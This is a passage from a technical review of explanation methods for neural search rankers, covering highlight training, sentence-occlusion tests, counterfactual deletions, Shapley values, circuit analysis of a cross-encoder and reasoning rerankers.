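On a scale from 0 to 100, FGR-ColBERT scored 64.5, its teacher Gemma 2 scored 62.8, and ColBERT without the extra training scored 51.7. FGR-ColBERT matched Gemma 2 with 110 million parameters, about 245 times fewer. Jarolím and Fajčík acknowledge that its 1.7-point lead over Gemma 2 may not be statistically significant.

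FGR-ColBERT's first 50 results included a relevant passage for 97.1% of queries, compared with 98% for the original ColBERT. The extra network added only about 0.8 milliseconds to a search that takes about 6 milliseconds, and it didn't increase the size of the stored index.

People don't agree closely on this task either, so an F1 of 64.5 may be better than it sounds. *Document Retrieval with Fine-grained Relevance Cues* (Jarolím, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.445 among three annotators on 160 samples from the same project. *Can LLMs Extract Human-like Fine-grained Evidence for Evidence-based Fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025), a related study of Czech and Slovak fact-checking, found that two people's marks had an F1 of 48, while two language models reached 55 and 56 against one of those people. These figures aren't directly comparable with 64.5, because that study matched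 the marked phrases differently and ignored common words, but they show that a model can agree with one person better than another person does.

A better comparison might be a system that highlights everything. In a user experiment in the thesis behind FGR-ColBERT, *Vyhledávání v dokumentech s jemnou granularitou určování relevance* (Jarolím, 2025), the extracted text covered 38% of the tokens on average. If people mark a similar share, highlighting the entire passage would give 38% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 55%. By that standard, FGR-ColBERT's highlights are a modest improvement, and those of the original ColBERT may be no better than highlighting everything.

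### Whether the highlights explain the ranking

FGR-ColBERT's highlights don't affect its ranking score. It computes the score from the original vectors and the highlights from the extra network's output. Randomizing that network's weights would make the highlights meaningless but leave every passage's score and rank unchanged. Provence similarly uses separate outputs to score a passage and select its sentences.

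The two calculations also favour different tokens. For the query about storing cooked beans, the tokens that enter the score are likely to include "beans" and "fridge", because they match words in the query, whereas people would mark "three to four days". Each query token draws on only one passage token, so one could list the tokens that enter the score and their exact shares, as with the sentences in BERT-3S. This list would be closer to the ranker's workings, but still incomplete, because the vector for "beans" can carry information from the rest of the passage. It would probably also overlap less with what people mark.

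Training on labels makes highlights more plausible, because the loss rewards agreement with the labels, but not more faithful, because the labels are the same whatever the ranker relied on. Suppose FGR-ColBERT had learned to rank by the sentence "THIS IS A BUG", which Leonhardt and colleagues planted in relevant documents. Gemma would presumably have marked the real answer instead, and FGR-ColBERT would have learned to highlight that answer too. An engineer would see sensible highlights on every result and have no reason to suspect a fault. By contrast, Select-And-Rank's selections immediately revealed its reliance on the planted sentence.

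Wrongly ranked pages have a similar problem. Jarolím and Fajčík trained FGR-ColBERT to highlight using only relevant passages, so it tends to highlight something even where nothing is relevant. They don't consider this harmful, but when an irrelevant page ranks high, the model highlights the words that look most like an answer, and those words may have had nothing to do with the page's rank.

The highlights and the ranking start from the same vectors and train together, so learning to highlight the evidence might also make the ranker rely on it more. Showing this would take a test such as comprehensiveness, but the reported results measure agreement with people and retrieval quality. Jarolím and Fajčík claim only that the highlights are plausible.

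Labels could influence the ranking more if the ranker used the labelled text to compute its score. For example, a system like Select-And-Rank could train its selector on FiRA's marks, so its ranker would have to work from sentences that people consider relevant.

An early version of FGR-ColBERT suggests that tying highlights more closely to the ranking may make retrieval worse. Its highlights used the ranking vectors themselves, before the system scaled them to a standard length. Jarolím reports that as training raised the highlights' F1 to 0.67, the model's retrieval score fell from 0.98 to 0.83. Giving the highlights a separate transformation avoided most of this loss, but it also lets the highlights change without any change in the ranking.

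## Testing explanations by removing sentences

FGR-ColBERT's highlights can match what people would mark and still have nothing to do with the score. To find out what a ranker relied on, researchers can change the document and see how the ranker's output changes. The simplest way is *occlusion*, deleting a sentence and measuring the change in score. It works on any ranker that takes in text and returns a score, even if its inner workings are secret.

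### Occlusion on five rankers

Pandian and colleagues used occlusion to compare BM25 with four neural rankers: ColBERT, TCT-ColBERT (which turns each text into a single vector), and the cross-encoders MonoT5 and MonoElectra. The neural rankers reordered BM25's first 1,000 results for 54 queries from TREC-DL 2020.

The importance of a sentence dᵢ in document D for query Q is the relative drop in the ranker's score θ when the sentence is missing:

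φ(dᵢ) = (θ(Q, D) − θ(Q, D without dᵢ)) / θ(Q, D)

The formula works only with positive scores. If deleting a sentence lowered a document's score from −2 to −3, the sentence's importance would be −0.5, so a helpful sentence would look harmful.

The procedure for selecting m sentences is greedy:

1. Delete each sentence in turn, putting it back before deleting the next, and calculate φ.
2. Select the sentence with the highest φ and remove it for good.
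3. Repeat with the shortened document until there are m sentences.

Pandian and colleagues evaluated the selections with two measures. Mean Rank Correlation (MRC) is a ranking version of sufficiency:

MRC = (1/|𝒬|) · Σ_Q σ(M(Q), M̂(Q))

Here 𝒬 is the set of queries, M(Q) is the ranker's top k documents in their original order, and M̂(Q) is the same documents after the ranker has rescored them from their selected sentences alone. The function σ is a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ:

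τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the order is unchanged, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

Mean Explanation Relevance (MER) measures overlap with passages that assessors judged relevant:

MER = (1/(|𝒬|·m·k)) · Σ_Q Σᵢ Σⱼ max_r ω(dᵢⱼ, r)

For the j-th selected sentence of the i-th document, the formula takes the relevant passage r in that document that is most similar to the sentence, where ω is cosine similarity. A document with no relevant passage adds zero. The passage judgements came from TREC-DL's separate passage task, and the researchers matched passages to documents by web address and wording.

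These are the results for long documents, with one selected sentence each:

| Ranker | MRC, top 10 | MRC, top 50 | MER, top 10 | MER, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.166 | 0.180 | 0.202 | 0.182 |
| ColBERT | 0.206 | 0.280 | 0.185 | 0.165 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| MonoT5 | 0.213 | 0.327 | 0.204 | 0.170 |
| MonoElectra | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.174 |

Ten documents form 45 pairs. If σ is Kendall's τ, MonoElectra's 0.249 means that about 28 pairs kept their order and 17 reversed it. Random scores would keep about half in order, so even the best result is only modestly better than chance. One sentence preserved the order better for short passages, which average 3.4 sentences. ColBERT had the highest MRC for the top 10 passages, at 0.450, or about 33 pairs in the original order.

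Pandian and colleagues treat MRC as a measure of how well a given method can explain a ranker. But BM25 has the lowest MRC on documents, even though anyone can calculate its scores by hand from word counts. A low MRC may therefore mean only that one sentence is a poor substitute for the document.

The differences in MER are too small to support strong conclusions about the rankers. TCT-ColBERT had the highest MER for the top 10 documents, and the researchers suggest that it puts more weight on relevant text. But for the top 50, BM25 had the highest MER and MonoElectra was the best neural ranker. MER also depends on ranking quality. If only half of the top 10 documents contain a known relevant passage, MER can't exceed 0.5, however good the selected sentences are.

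Selecting more sentences mostly raised MRC and lowered MER. Some of the rise in MRC is automatic, because the selected text gets closer to the full document. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models and proposes comparing methods only when they keep the same expected amount of information. For rankers, a simple first step would be to limit each explanation to the same number of words.

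### How scoring by the best chunk affects the results

Pandian and colleagues split each long document into separate three-sentence chunks and used the MaxP rule, which gives a document the score of its highest-scoring chunk. This scoring method limits what can be learned by deleting sentences.

Take the page about storing beans, with sentences 1 to 3 in one chunk and sentences 4 and 5 in another. Suppose the chunks score 0.80 and 0.78, and their boundaries stay fixed when a sentence is deleted:

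| Deleted sentence | Score of chunk 1–3 | Score of chunk 4–5 | Document score | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | – |
| 1 (cooking in bulk) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| 2 (the answer) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| 3 (containers) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.013 |
| 4 (the answer again) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 (a recipe) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |

The document's score can't fall below that of the second-best chunk, so sentences 1 and 2 tie, although the first chunk depends far more on sentence 2. If the procedure happens to select sentence 1, which is about cooking in bulk, the page gets a low score when the ranker rescores it from that sentence. This lowers MRC if the page's rivals keep their scores. MER also falls, because the sentence has little in common with the relevant passage. Neither result would show that the ranker had relied on the wrong text. Measuring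 the drop in the best chunk's own score would break the tie, because the drop is 0.50 for sentence 2 and 0.10 for sentence 1.

The best chunk alone determines the score, so using it as the explanation would give an MRC of 1. The low MRC values therefore mainly show how poorly one sentence replaces a three-sentence chunk. Selecting three sentences greedily might not recover the best chunk either. After the procedure removes sentence 2, the second chunk determines the score, and the procedure selects sentence 4 next.

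### CREDENCE: pushing a page out of the results

Removal tests can also target a document's rank. *CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that looks for the fewest sentences whose removal pushes a document out of the top k. These sentences give a *counterfactual* explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result.

CREDENCE counts the query words in each sentence. It then tries deleting single sentences, starting with those that contain the most query words. If no single deletion works, it tries pairs in order of their combined count, then groups of three, and so on. Because it tries all smaller sets first, the first set that works is as small as possible.

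In the CREDENCE paper's example, a user searches a collection of Covid-19 articles for "covid outbreak" with k set to 10. MonoT5 gives third place to a fake news article that claims vaccines contain 5G tracking microchips. The article's first and last sentences each contain both query words, so CREDENCE tries deleting each of them first. No single deletion moves the article out of the top 10, but deleting both of these sentences moves it to rank 11. The tool then shows the article with the two sentences crossed out.

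The user learns that the article's place in the top ten depends on two sentences that mention the outbreak. This is useful but not very surprising, since many articles would fall if they lost the sentences that contain the query words. The article could also have fallen much further in a longer list. On the page where users edit documents themselves, CREDENCE reranks only k + 1 documents, so 11 is the lowest possible rank, and the search for deletions may work the same way.

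CREDENCE can also add words to the query. The article rises to second place for "covid outbreak 5G" and to first for "covid outbreak 5G microchip". Another function finds similar documents outside the top ten. For this article, it returned a near copy that lacks the words "covid" and "outbreak". Rorseth and colleagues think the copy probably ranks lower because it lacks those words. This comparison is less precise than a deletion, but both texts are real documents.

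Searching for sentences to delete can become very slow, because an average TREC-DL document of 56 sentences has 1,540 pairs and 27,720 groups of three. Counting query words speeds up the search when the important sentences share words with the query, but not when they share none, as with a sentence such as "Three to four days in a sealed tub".

Deleting sentences is also a poor way to find out why a good page ranks low, because the cause may be something the page lacks. Chandna and Sen (2024), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, look for words to add instead. For each query, they train a simple classifier to predict whether the ranker will put a document in the top k, then search for words that change the prediction when added. With MonoT5 on MS MARCO documents, adding these words improved a document's rank in up to 74% of cases. Adding the missing query words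 did so in 54%, and adding prominent words from the top five documents in 68%. A rise of one place counts as a success, so these figures don't measure how often a document entered the top k.

### When a page repeats itself

Occlusion can also give misleading results when sentences repeat each other and the ranker processes the whole bean page at once. Suppose the page scores 0.80, and sentences 2 and 4 both give the answer. Deleting only sentence 2 lowers the score to 0.78, and deleting only sentence 4 lowers it to 0.79, but deleting both lowers it to 0.30. Occlusion gives the two sentences an importance of 0.02 and 0.01 before dividing by the original score, although deleting them together lowers the score by 0.50. If deleting the sentence about cooking in bulk lowers the score by 0.04, that sentence will look like the main reason for the page's score.

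The greedy procedure partly corrects this if it selects more than one sentence and removes one of the two answers first. But it then gives very different importance to two sentences that say the same thing. If it removes sentence 2 first, that sentence gets a φ of 0.025, and sentence 4 gets (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.78, or about 0.62.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the credit more evenly. They average a sentence's effect over all the orders in which the sentences could be added. If we keep the other three sentences in place, we can add sentences 2 and 4 in only two orders. Sentence 2 adds 0.49 when it comes first (from 0.30 to 0.79) and 0.02 when it comes second (from 0.78 to 0.80), for an average of 0.255. Sentence 4 gets 0.245. The two values sum to 0.50, the total increase from adding both sentences. But computing exact Shapley values for all the sentences requires the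 score of every possible subset, and 56 sentences have about 72 quadrillion subsets.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how repetition affects models that answer questions about long documents. They covered the place that a benchmark listed as the source of a fact, but left a copy elsewhere in the input. Each of four models had answered 25 to 32 questions correctly before the change, and still answered 76 to 94% of those correctly afterward. When the researchers covered every copy they had found, the models answered only 20 to 53% correctly. For 41 to 56% of the questions, covering one copy would have wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact.

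Their remedy is to find all the copies and hide them together. An automatic version closed 78% of the gap between hiding one copy and hiding all the copies they had marked, although it still missed many copies. On the bean page, this would mean deleting sentences 2 and 4 together. CREDENCE would also find this pair if deleting both sentences pushed the page out of the top k and no smaller deletion did.

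Yuan and colleagues point out that even this doesn't show which copy the model used. If a ranker scores a page by its best chunk, we do know which copy it used, because only that chunk determined the score. For such a ranker, CREDENCE might return sentences 2 and 4 because removing only one of them would leave the page in the top ten, even though the score came from the chunk with sentence 2.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives a piece of text credit only for what the rest of the input can't supply. Sentences 2 and 4 would both get almost no credit. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a sentence is indispensable, but it wouldn't show why the page ranks high.

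Another option is to search through sets of words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) started from ten random selections and repeatedly changed them, keeping each change that helped. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, this search scored 72.8 out of 100 for comprehensiveness, compared with 52.0 for LIME and 55.8 for taking the best of many random selections. Each method used about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, so an engineer could use the search to check a few suspicious results but probably not to explain every query.

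Faster methods predict the effect of deletions without making them. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to do this from the attention weights of classifiers built on language models. The model found text that people had marked as evidence more accurately than real deletions did, and 33 to 36 times faster. The two methods did about equally well when a single piece of text could change the prediction, but deletion did worse when, for example, the evidence was duplicated.

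However, agreement with people is a test of plausibility. Jevidence can also find the evidence for the correct answer when the classifier gives a wrong one. That evidence is useful for checking the answer, but it doesn't explain the classifier's mistake.

### Deletion creates unfamiliar text

Deleting a sentence can also damage the text around it. If the bean page loses the sentence that introduces the beans, it is no longer clear what "It" refers to in "It keeps for three to four days." The score may fall because the ranker has lost evidence or because the remaining text is unlike anything in its training data.

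Hase and colleagues argue that such inputs make explanations depend on arbitrary details of training. In their example, a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's importance is tested by replacing it with a blank token and measuring the change in the model's output. Its training included no blanks, so its response to one depends largely on things like its random starting weights. People expect the word's importance to reflect what the model learned from data, but it partly reflects this arbitrary response.

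The effect depends on how one removes text. Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs of BERT-era classifiers in different ways. With one classifier of film-review sentences, deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than keeping them but blocking attention to them. In some tests, replacing the words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy even more.

Their main remedy is to train the model on text with words removed. For every training example, they added a copy that kept the label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Average accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points, while accuracy on text with words removed improved by up to 22.9 points. After this training, it made little difference how they removed the words.

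After retraining, the comprehensiveness of the best random selections on BoolQ also fell, from 55.8 to 31.6. This suggests that much of the original score came from the model's reaction to unfamiliar text, although the retrained model may also have relied on different words.

Removing one sentence from a long page changes it much less than removing most of its words. MRC is more prone to the problem because the ranker has to score a single sentence out of context. Select-And-Rank should be less sensitive to missing sentences because it was trained on varied selections from each page, which gives its removal test an advantage over the same test on an ordinary ranker.

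Training on damaged text also produces a new ranker, so this method can't explain one already in use. For an existing ranker, an engineer could delete other sentences of similar length and check whether the score falls by as much. This shows how deleting a sentence generally affects the score, but it can't rule out that one particular deletion left the text unusually confusing.

### A rank depends on the other documents

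The same drop in score can move the bean page down several places or not at all, depending on how close the other pages' scores are. A sentence's φ therefore can't show how much the sentence matters for the page's rank.

In *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers*, Lyu and Anand (2023) distinguish between explaining one document's score (pointwise), why one document ranks above another (pairwise), and a whole ranking (listwise). They treat a ranking as a set of preferences between pairs of documents, so a ranking of three documents has three preferences. A good listwise explanation should account for as many of these preferences as possible.

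Lyu and Anand's explanations consist of words added to the query and simple rankers that use them. In one example, a neural ranker orders three documents for the query "keyboard review". Counting the query words in each document reproduces one of the three pairwise preferences. Adding "music" to the query reproduces two, which suggests that the neural ranker treated the query as being about musical instruments. The neural ranker gives the documents in the third pair almost equal scores, so Lyu and Anand also report results without such pairs.

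Multiplex selects up to ten words for three simple rankers. One counts matching words, another gives more weight to matches in early paragraphs, and the third compares word meanings. For a BERT ranker on TREC-DL 2019, Multiplex accounted for 86% of the pairs, or 93% when close pairs were excluded. The original query words alone accounted for 81% and 82%, respectively.

These figures are less impressive than they seem, because a pair counts as explained if any one of the three simple rankers puts it in the right order. If the rankers guessed independently at random, at least one would be right for 1 − (1/2)³ of the pairs, or 87.5%. The three rankers are related, so their chance level is probably lower, but the 86% is hard to interpret without knowing that level.

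Lyu and Anand choose words for a whole ranking at once, whereas Pandian and colleagues choose each document's sentence separately and then measure how well the sentences reproduce the order. Choosing sentences separately may be another reason for the low MRC, because a sentence can account for much of a page's score without showing why the page ranks above a similar one.

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) uses an invented ranker of job candidates to show the difference between explaining scores and explaining their order. The ranker adds up skills, experience and grades, and in most cases multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate doesn't meet the job's requirements. When every candidate meets them, the requirements feature keeps all the scores high but doesn't affect their order. Shapley values for individual scores still give this feature high importance. RankingSHAP instead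 calculates Shapley values for how closely the order matches the original, measured for example by Kendall's τ, and gives the feature a value close to zero.

The same could happen with sentences if every page in the top ten has a sentence identifying its topic as cooked beans. Those sentences would explain why the pages score well but not why one ranks above another. RankingSHAP can't be applied directly to sentences because it hides the same feature in every document at once, and the bean page's second sentence has no exact counterpart on other pages. One could group sentences by meaning, or hide sentences in one page and measure how far that page moves in the ranking. Heuss and colleagues suggest the movement of one document as a possible target, but their main experiments used numerical features.

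In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) calculate Shapley values for nDCG instead. They tested the method on rerankers built on BERT, T5 and Llama 2, and report 25.8% higher fidelity than the best earlier method. When people supply the relevance grades, these values explain the quality of a ranking, so words that lift an irrelevant page would get a negative value. Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest using the ranker's own scores as grades when there are no human ones, which brings the measure closer to explaining the ranker's order.

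The RankSHAP paper criticizes RankingSHAP for violating basic rules for assigning credit fairly, such as that the credits should sum to the total effect. Heuss and colleagues say that RankingSHAP follows these rules. The two groups seem to disagree about what the total is, since RankingSHAP's credits sum to a change in similarity to the original order, while RankSHAP's sum to a change in ranking quality.

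The same ideas have since spread to other kinds of ranking. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) explains why an answer to a database-like query moved up or down. These queries have so few parts that it can calculate the Shapley values exactly, which isn't feasible for the sentences of a long web page.

### Rerankers that return only an order

Removal tests are harder with large language models that sort a whole list. In *Re³Rank* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol received a question and 50 passages in one call and returned the labels of the ten most useful passages in order. The model returned no scores, so a removal test can only check whether deleting a sentence changes the order. The other 40 passages keep their order from the first search, so deleting a sentence from one of them has no visible effect unless it changes the top ten.

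Each deletion requires another call with the full list. Testing every sentence in 50 passages of three sentences each would take 151 calls, including one for the original order. The order may also change for reasons unrelated to the deletion. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* rates these rerankers as highly sensitive to input order, and Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when they repeated the same question with the same pages. A removal test should therefore include repeated runs on the unchanged list.

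Asking the model which text mattered would take much less computation than removing sentences, but it seems unreliable. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B answered yes-or-no questions from several documents and was asked to name the document whose removal would most change its decision. It named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions. However, the test identified the right document by deleting one document at a time, so it may have underestimated the importance of documents that repeated each other.

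## What the ranker does with the sentences it reads

A hard selection, such as the 20 sentences that Select-And-Rank passes on, shows what text the scoring model received, but not how the model turned that text into a score. Researchers can study that by tracing the computation inside the network. Some newer rankers also write out reasons for their scores, but those reasons may have nothing to do with the scores.

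### A cross-encoder that resembles BM25

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, examined MiniLM, a small 12-layer cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. They wanted to know whether it had learned something like BM25, whose score for a document is

score = Σₜ idf(t) · f(t) · (k + 1) / (f(t) + k · (1 − b + b · L / L̄))

For each query word t, f(t) is how often the word occurs in the document, and idf(t) is high if few documents in the collection contain it. L is the document's length and L̄ the average length. The constant k controls how quickly the gain from each repetition shrinks, and b controls the penalty for long documents. With k = 1 and a document of average length, one occurrence counts as 1, two as 1.33 and three as 1.5.

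Nobody built this formula into MiniLM, so Lu and colleagues had to look for its parts among the model's attention heads. They used pairs of documents with one small difference. For a query that includes "Quebec", one document might be "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and the other the same sentence followed by an extra "Quebec". In a second set, the extra word was only similar in meaning, such as "Toronto". They then used a method called path patching:

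1. Run the model on the original document and store what every head outputs.
2. Do the same for the changed document.
3. Run the original again, but give one head the output it had for the changed document. Hold everything else fixed except one later part of the network, and record what that part now computes.
4. Run the original once more with only that later part's new value inserted, and measure how far the score moves.

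A large movement means that the head sends information about the extra word directly to the later part. Lu and colleagues started at the score and worked backwards, which led them to these parts:

| Part | Location | What it seems to do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix (the table of starting vectors for all tokens) | Before the first layer | Stores how rare each word is |
| 13 matching heads | Layers 0 to 8 | Connect query words to identical or similar words in the document |
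| 2 query heads | Layers 8 and 9 | Spread match information about the rarer query words to the other query words |
| 4 scoring heads | Layer 10 | Collect match information from the query words into the vector that produces the score |

The matching heads attend strongly to identical words and somewhat to similar ones. Each further occurrence of a query word adds less attention than the one before, much as in BM25. The effect of document length is less straightforward. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered the document's score but raised the average attention its words received, so later parts of the network must somehow separate the two effects.

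The four scoring heads focus on query words of different rarity. One attends mostly to the rarest query word, with a correlation of 0.88 between attention and rarity, while another attends mostly to common words. For the query about storing cooked beans, the first would probably focus on a word like "beans" and the other on words like "how" and "in". The same four heads mattered whether the extra word was identical to a query word or only similar to it.

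Lu and colleagues looked for where the model stores rarity by using singular value decomposition to split the embedding matrix into simple components, ordered by strength. The strongest component assigns one number to each token, and these numbers had a correlation of −0.71 with the tokens' rarity in MS MARCO.

### Testing the parts by changing them

Lu and colleagues edited the stored number to test whether the model uses it, which a correlation can't show. In one example, the query was "computer science department number" and the document was the word "computer" repeated. The document's score rose when they changed the number to make "computer" look rarer and fell when they made it look more common. Over most of the range, larger edits had larger effects, with some small reversals.

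They also disabled the 13 matching heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The average score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4, and that of documents with an extra similar word fell from −2.0 to −4.6. We would expect such close final scores if the model could no longer tell which documents matched. But 13 heads are almost a tenth of the model's 144, and disabling so many could do other damage. Disabling 13 other heads would show how much of the drop is specific to matching.

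Finally, they tried to reconstruct the score from the parts they had found:

predicted score = Σᵢ (aᵢ · rᵢ + bᵢ · mᵢ + cᵢ · rᵢ · mᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the stored rarity of query word i, and mᵢ is a weighted sum of the attention from that word to the document in the matching heads. The product rᵢ · mᵢ corresponds to the multiplication in BM25. Lu and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each query length, using queries from 12 datasets. The formula's scores had a median correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder's real scores, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25.

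A correlation of 0.84 means the formula accounts for about 70% of the variation in scores, a lot for such a simple formula. However, it takes its attention values from inside the cross-encoder, which has already computed which words match, the difficult part of the task. Lu and colleagues also report that the formula's average nDCG@10 was 0.451, 88% of the cross-encoder's 0.510. This is weaker evidence, because each query had only ten candidates and a formula with random inputs still reached 0.350. BM25 scored 0.527, more than the cross-encoder, so these candidates are of little use for studying what makes a cross-encoder better than BM25.

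The test documents also limit the conclusion. They differed by an added word, so path patching could find only the parts of the network that respond to added words. It would have missed any part that recognises "three to four days" as an answer to "how long". Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only attention heads, that the model may also use world knowledge, and that other word-matching formulas might fit as well as BM25.

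### What a highlighted sentence would leave out

Suppose MiniLM gives the bean page a high score and an explanation highlights the sentence "Cooked beans keep for three to four days in the fridge." Deleting the sentence lowers the score, so the highlight is faithful. A reader will probably assume that the model recognised the number of days as the answer, but the highlight would be the same if it hadn't. If the model works largely as Lu and colleagues describe, much of the score comes from "cooked", "beans" and "fridge", and changing "three to four days" to "a while" would make little difference.

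Some influences on the score are not in any sentence. For example, the model stores a value for how rare the word "beans" is, and editing that value changes pages' scores even when their text stays the same. Irrelevant sentences lower the score, but a highlight usually shows only the sentences that raise it.

An engineer can still tell from a highlight that the ranker is matching words when the highlighted sentence contains little besides those words. If a page ends with the single word "Quebec" and the explanation picks it out, the problem is immediately visible. An ordinary sentence contains both the matching words and the answer, so the engineer would have to edit individual words to separate their effects.

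Researchers have begun to study the internals of language models in the same way, for example in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025). Some rerankers also take their scores directly from attention heads. In *Re3Rank*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 1,152 heads. They scored each passage by the attention it received from the question in two of those heads. Without any training for ranking, the method raised the average nDCG@10 on nine benchmarks from 0.703 for the first search to 0.761.

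Information about relevance is therefore available in very few heads, as in MiniLM. But the method chooses heads because their attention predicts relevance, which doesn't show that the model relies on them when asked to write out a ranking. The attention-based reranker does rely on them, because it uses their attention as the score. The attention weights that Li and colleagues measured to explain EviRerank's results were not themselves the scores.

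### Verbal-R3: a comment, then a score

A language model can also give its reasons in words. In *Verbal-R3*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker that takes a question and one passage, writes a short comment about the evidence, and then gives a score from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (a direct answer). For the bean page, it might comment that the document gives a storage time of three to four days and so answers the question, and then give a score of 5. A second language model receives the three best comments instead of the passages, and either searches again or answers the question.

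GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, generated the training data by writing comments and scores for 500,000 pairs of questions and passages. After filtering, about 380,000 of these pairs were used to train rerankers with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In a plausibility check that used a model instead of human judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 98.5% of the comments reasonable.

The comments helped the second model to answer. These are the average shares of exactly correct answers on seven question sets, with a 3-billion-parameter answering model:

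| System | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 (a similar system without the reranker) | 38.8% |
| Verbal-R3 with full passages instead of comments | 42.7% |
| Verbal-R3 | 45.4% |

Verbal-R3 ranked documents poorly. On nine datasets from BEIR, a collection of varied search tasks, its 3-billion-parameter reranker averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.365. BM25, whose results it was reordering, scored 0.385, and MonoT5 scored 0.447. Park and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks may be inadequate for judging good rerankers.

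The coarse scores may be a simpler explanation. With 100 passages and only five possible scores, at least 20 passages must share a score. Verbal-R3 breaks ties by the strength of the model's output for the score it chose. When two passages both score 2, this can rank one that is clearly a 2 above one that is almost a 3. If the BEIR tests used the same rule, that rule would have put many passages in the wrong order.

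Comparing comments with full passages tests what the answering model does with a comment, but not whether the comment influenced the score. Explanations like these are often given without testing that influence. Vargas and Pedronette (2025), in *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs!*, describe a "self-explaining" reranker that marks the important words in each passage, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet assessed the quality of its explanations.

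### Whether changing the comment changes the score

According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), if a model depends on a written step, changing that step should change the output predictably. One could test this with Verbal-R3 by keeping the question and the bean page the same, replacing the comment with one saying that the page covers only cooking in bulk, and checking whether the score drops from 5 to 1. The score can depend on the comment because the model writes the comment first, but the model also has the page and might give a 5 whatever the comment says.

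Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, ran a related test on a reranker that writes a longer chain of reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models to reason about a passage and then output "true" or "false". The relevance score is the probability that a softmax over these two words gives to "true". They then replaced all the reasoning with one fixed line in which the model says that it has finished thinking. These are the nDCG@10 results on MS MARCO and on BRIGHT, a benchmark designed to require reasoning:

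| Model size | MS MARCO, own reasoning | MS MARCO, fixed line | BRIGHT, own reasoning | BRIGHT, fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.559 | 0.567 | 0.156 | 0.116 |
| 3 billion | 0.578 | 0.583 | 0.236 | 0.234 |
| 7 billion | 0.574 | 0.588 | 0.278 | 0.308 |

The largest model ranked documents better without its reasoning. A model of the same size that was not trained to write reasoning scored higher still, at 0.624 and 0.310.

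The reasoning still affected the scores. The largest model scored almost every passage close to 0 or 1 when it used its own reasoning, but about 21% of its scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9 with the fixed line. Jedidi and colleagues think that the reasoning pushes the model towards a firm verdict, which makes partly relevant passages harder to rank.

In one example, the query is about how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mostly compares jammed and broken fingers but mentions that a splint can treat both. The model's reasoning describes the passage as "somewhat relevant" and lists what is missing, then concludes that the answer is true. The score is 0.999, compared with 0.810 for the fixed line. Someone who read the reasoning would expect a middling score, but the score doesn't reflect the reservations in the text.

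The same example gives more direct evidence that the text affects the score. When Jedidi and colleagues had the model write its reasoning eight times and averaged the scores, the passage's score fell from 0.999 to 0.877. The query and the passage stayed the same, so any difference between the scores must come from the reasoning. Seven scores near 1 and one near 0 would give about this average, so one of the eight texts may have ended in the opposite verdict.

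It is still unclear which part of the reasoning matters. The text in the example ends with the verdict, so the score may simply repeat it, whether or not the reasons led to it. To test the reasons, one could change a claim in the middle, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the claim is changed to say that the passage never mentions a treatment and the model still outputs "true", the claim about treatment probably didn't matter.

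Re3Rank, the full version of the attention-based reranker, is designed so that its written reasoning affects the score. One model writes reasoning about the question and all the passages, and another scores each passage by the attention it receives from the words of that reasoning. When Yan and colleagues trained only the writing model, the share of relevant passages that reached the top three rose from 71.7% to 73.3%. The scoring model was unchanged, so the different reasoning changed the ranking.

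However, the training rewarded the reasoning only for improving the ranking. Yan and colleagues warn that the reasoning may not be readable and say they haven't checked whether it is correct. Such reasoning can improve a ranking and still explain it poorly to people, because words that direct attention to the right passage need not give a true reason for choosing it.

### Two comparisons from outside ranking

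Tests on question-answering models are more common than tests on rerankers and can serve as analogies, although writing an answer is a different task from scoring a page.

By analogy, a citation can be correct even if the model didn't rely on the cited document. For example, a model may know from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, state it, and then look for a document that supports it. Wallat and colleagues call this "post-rationalization".

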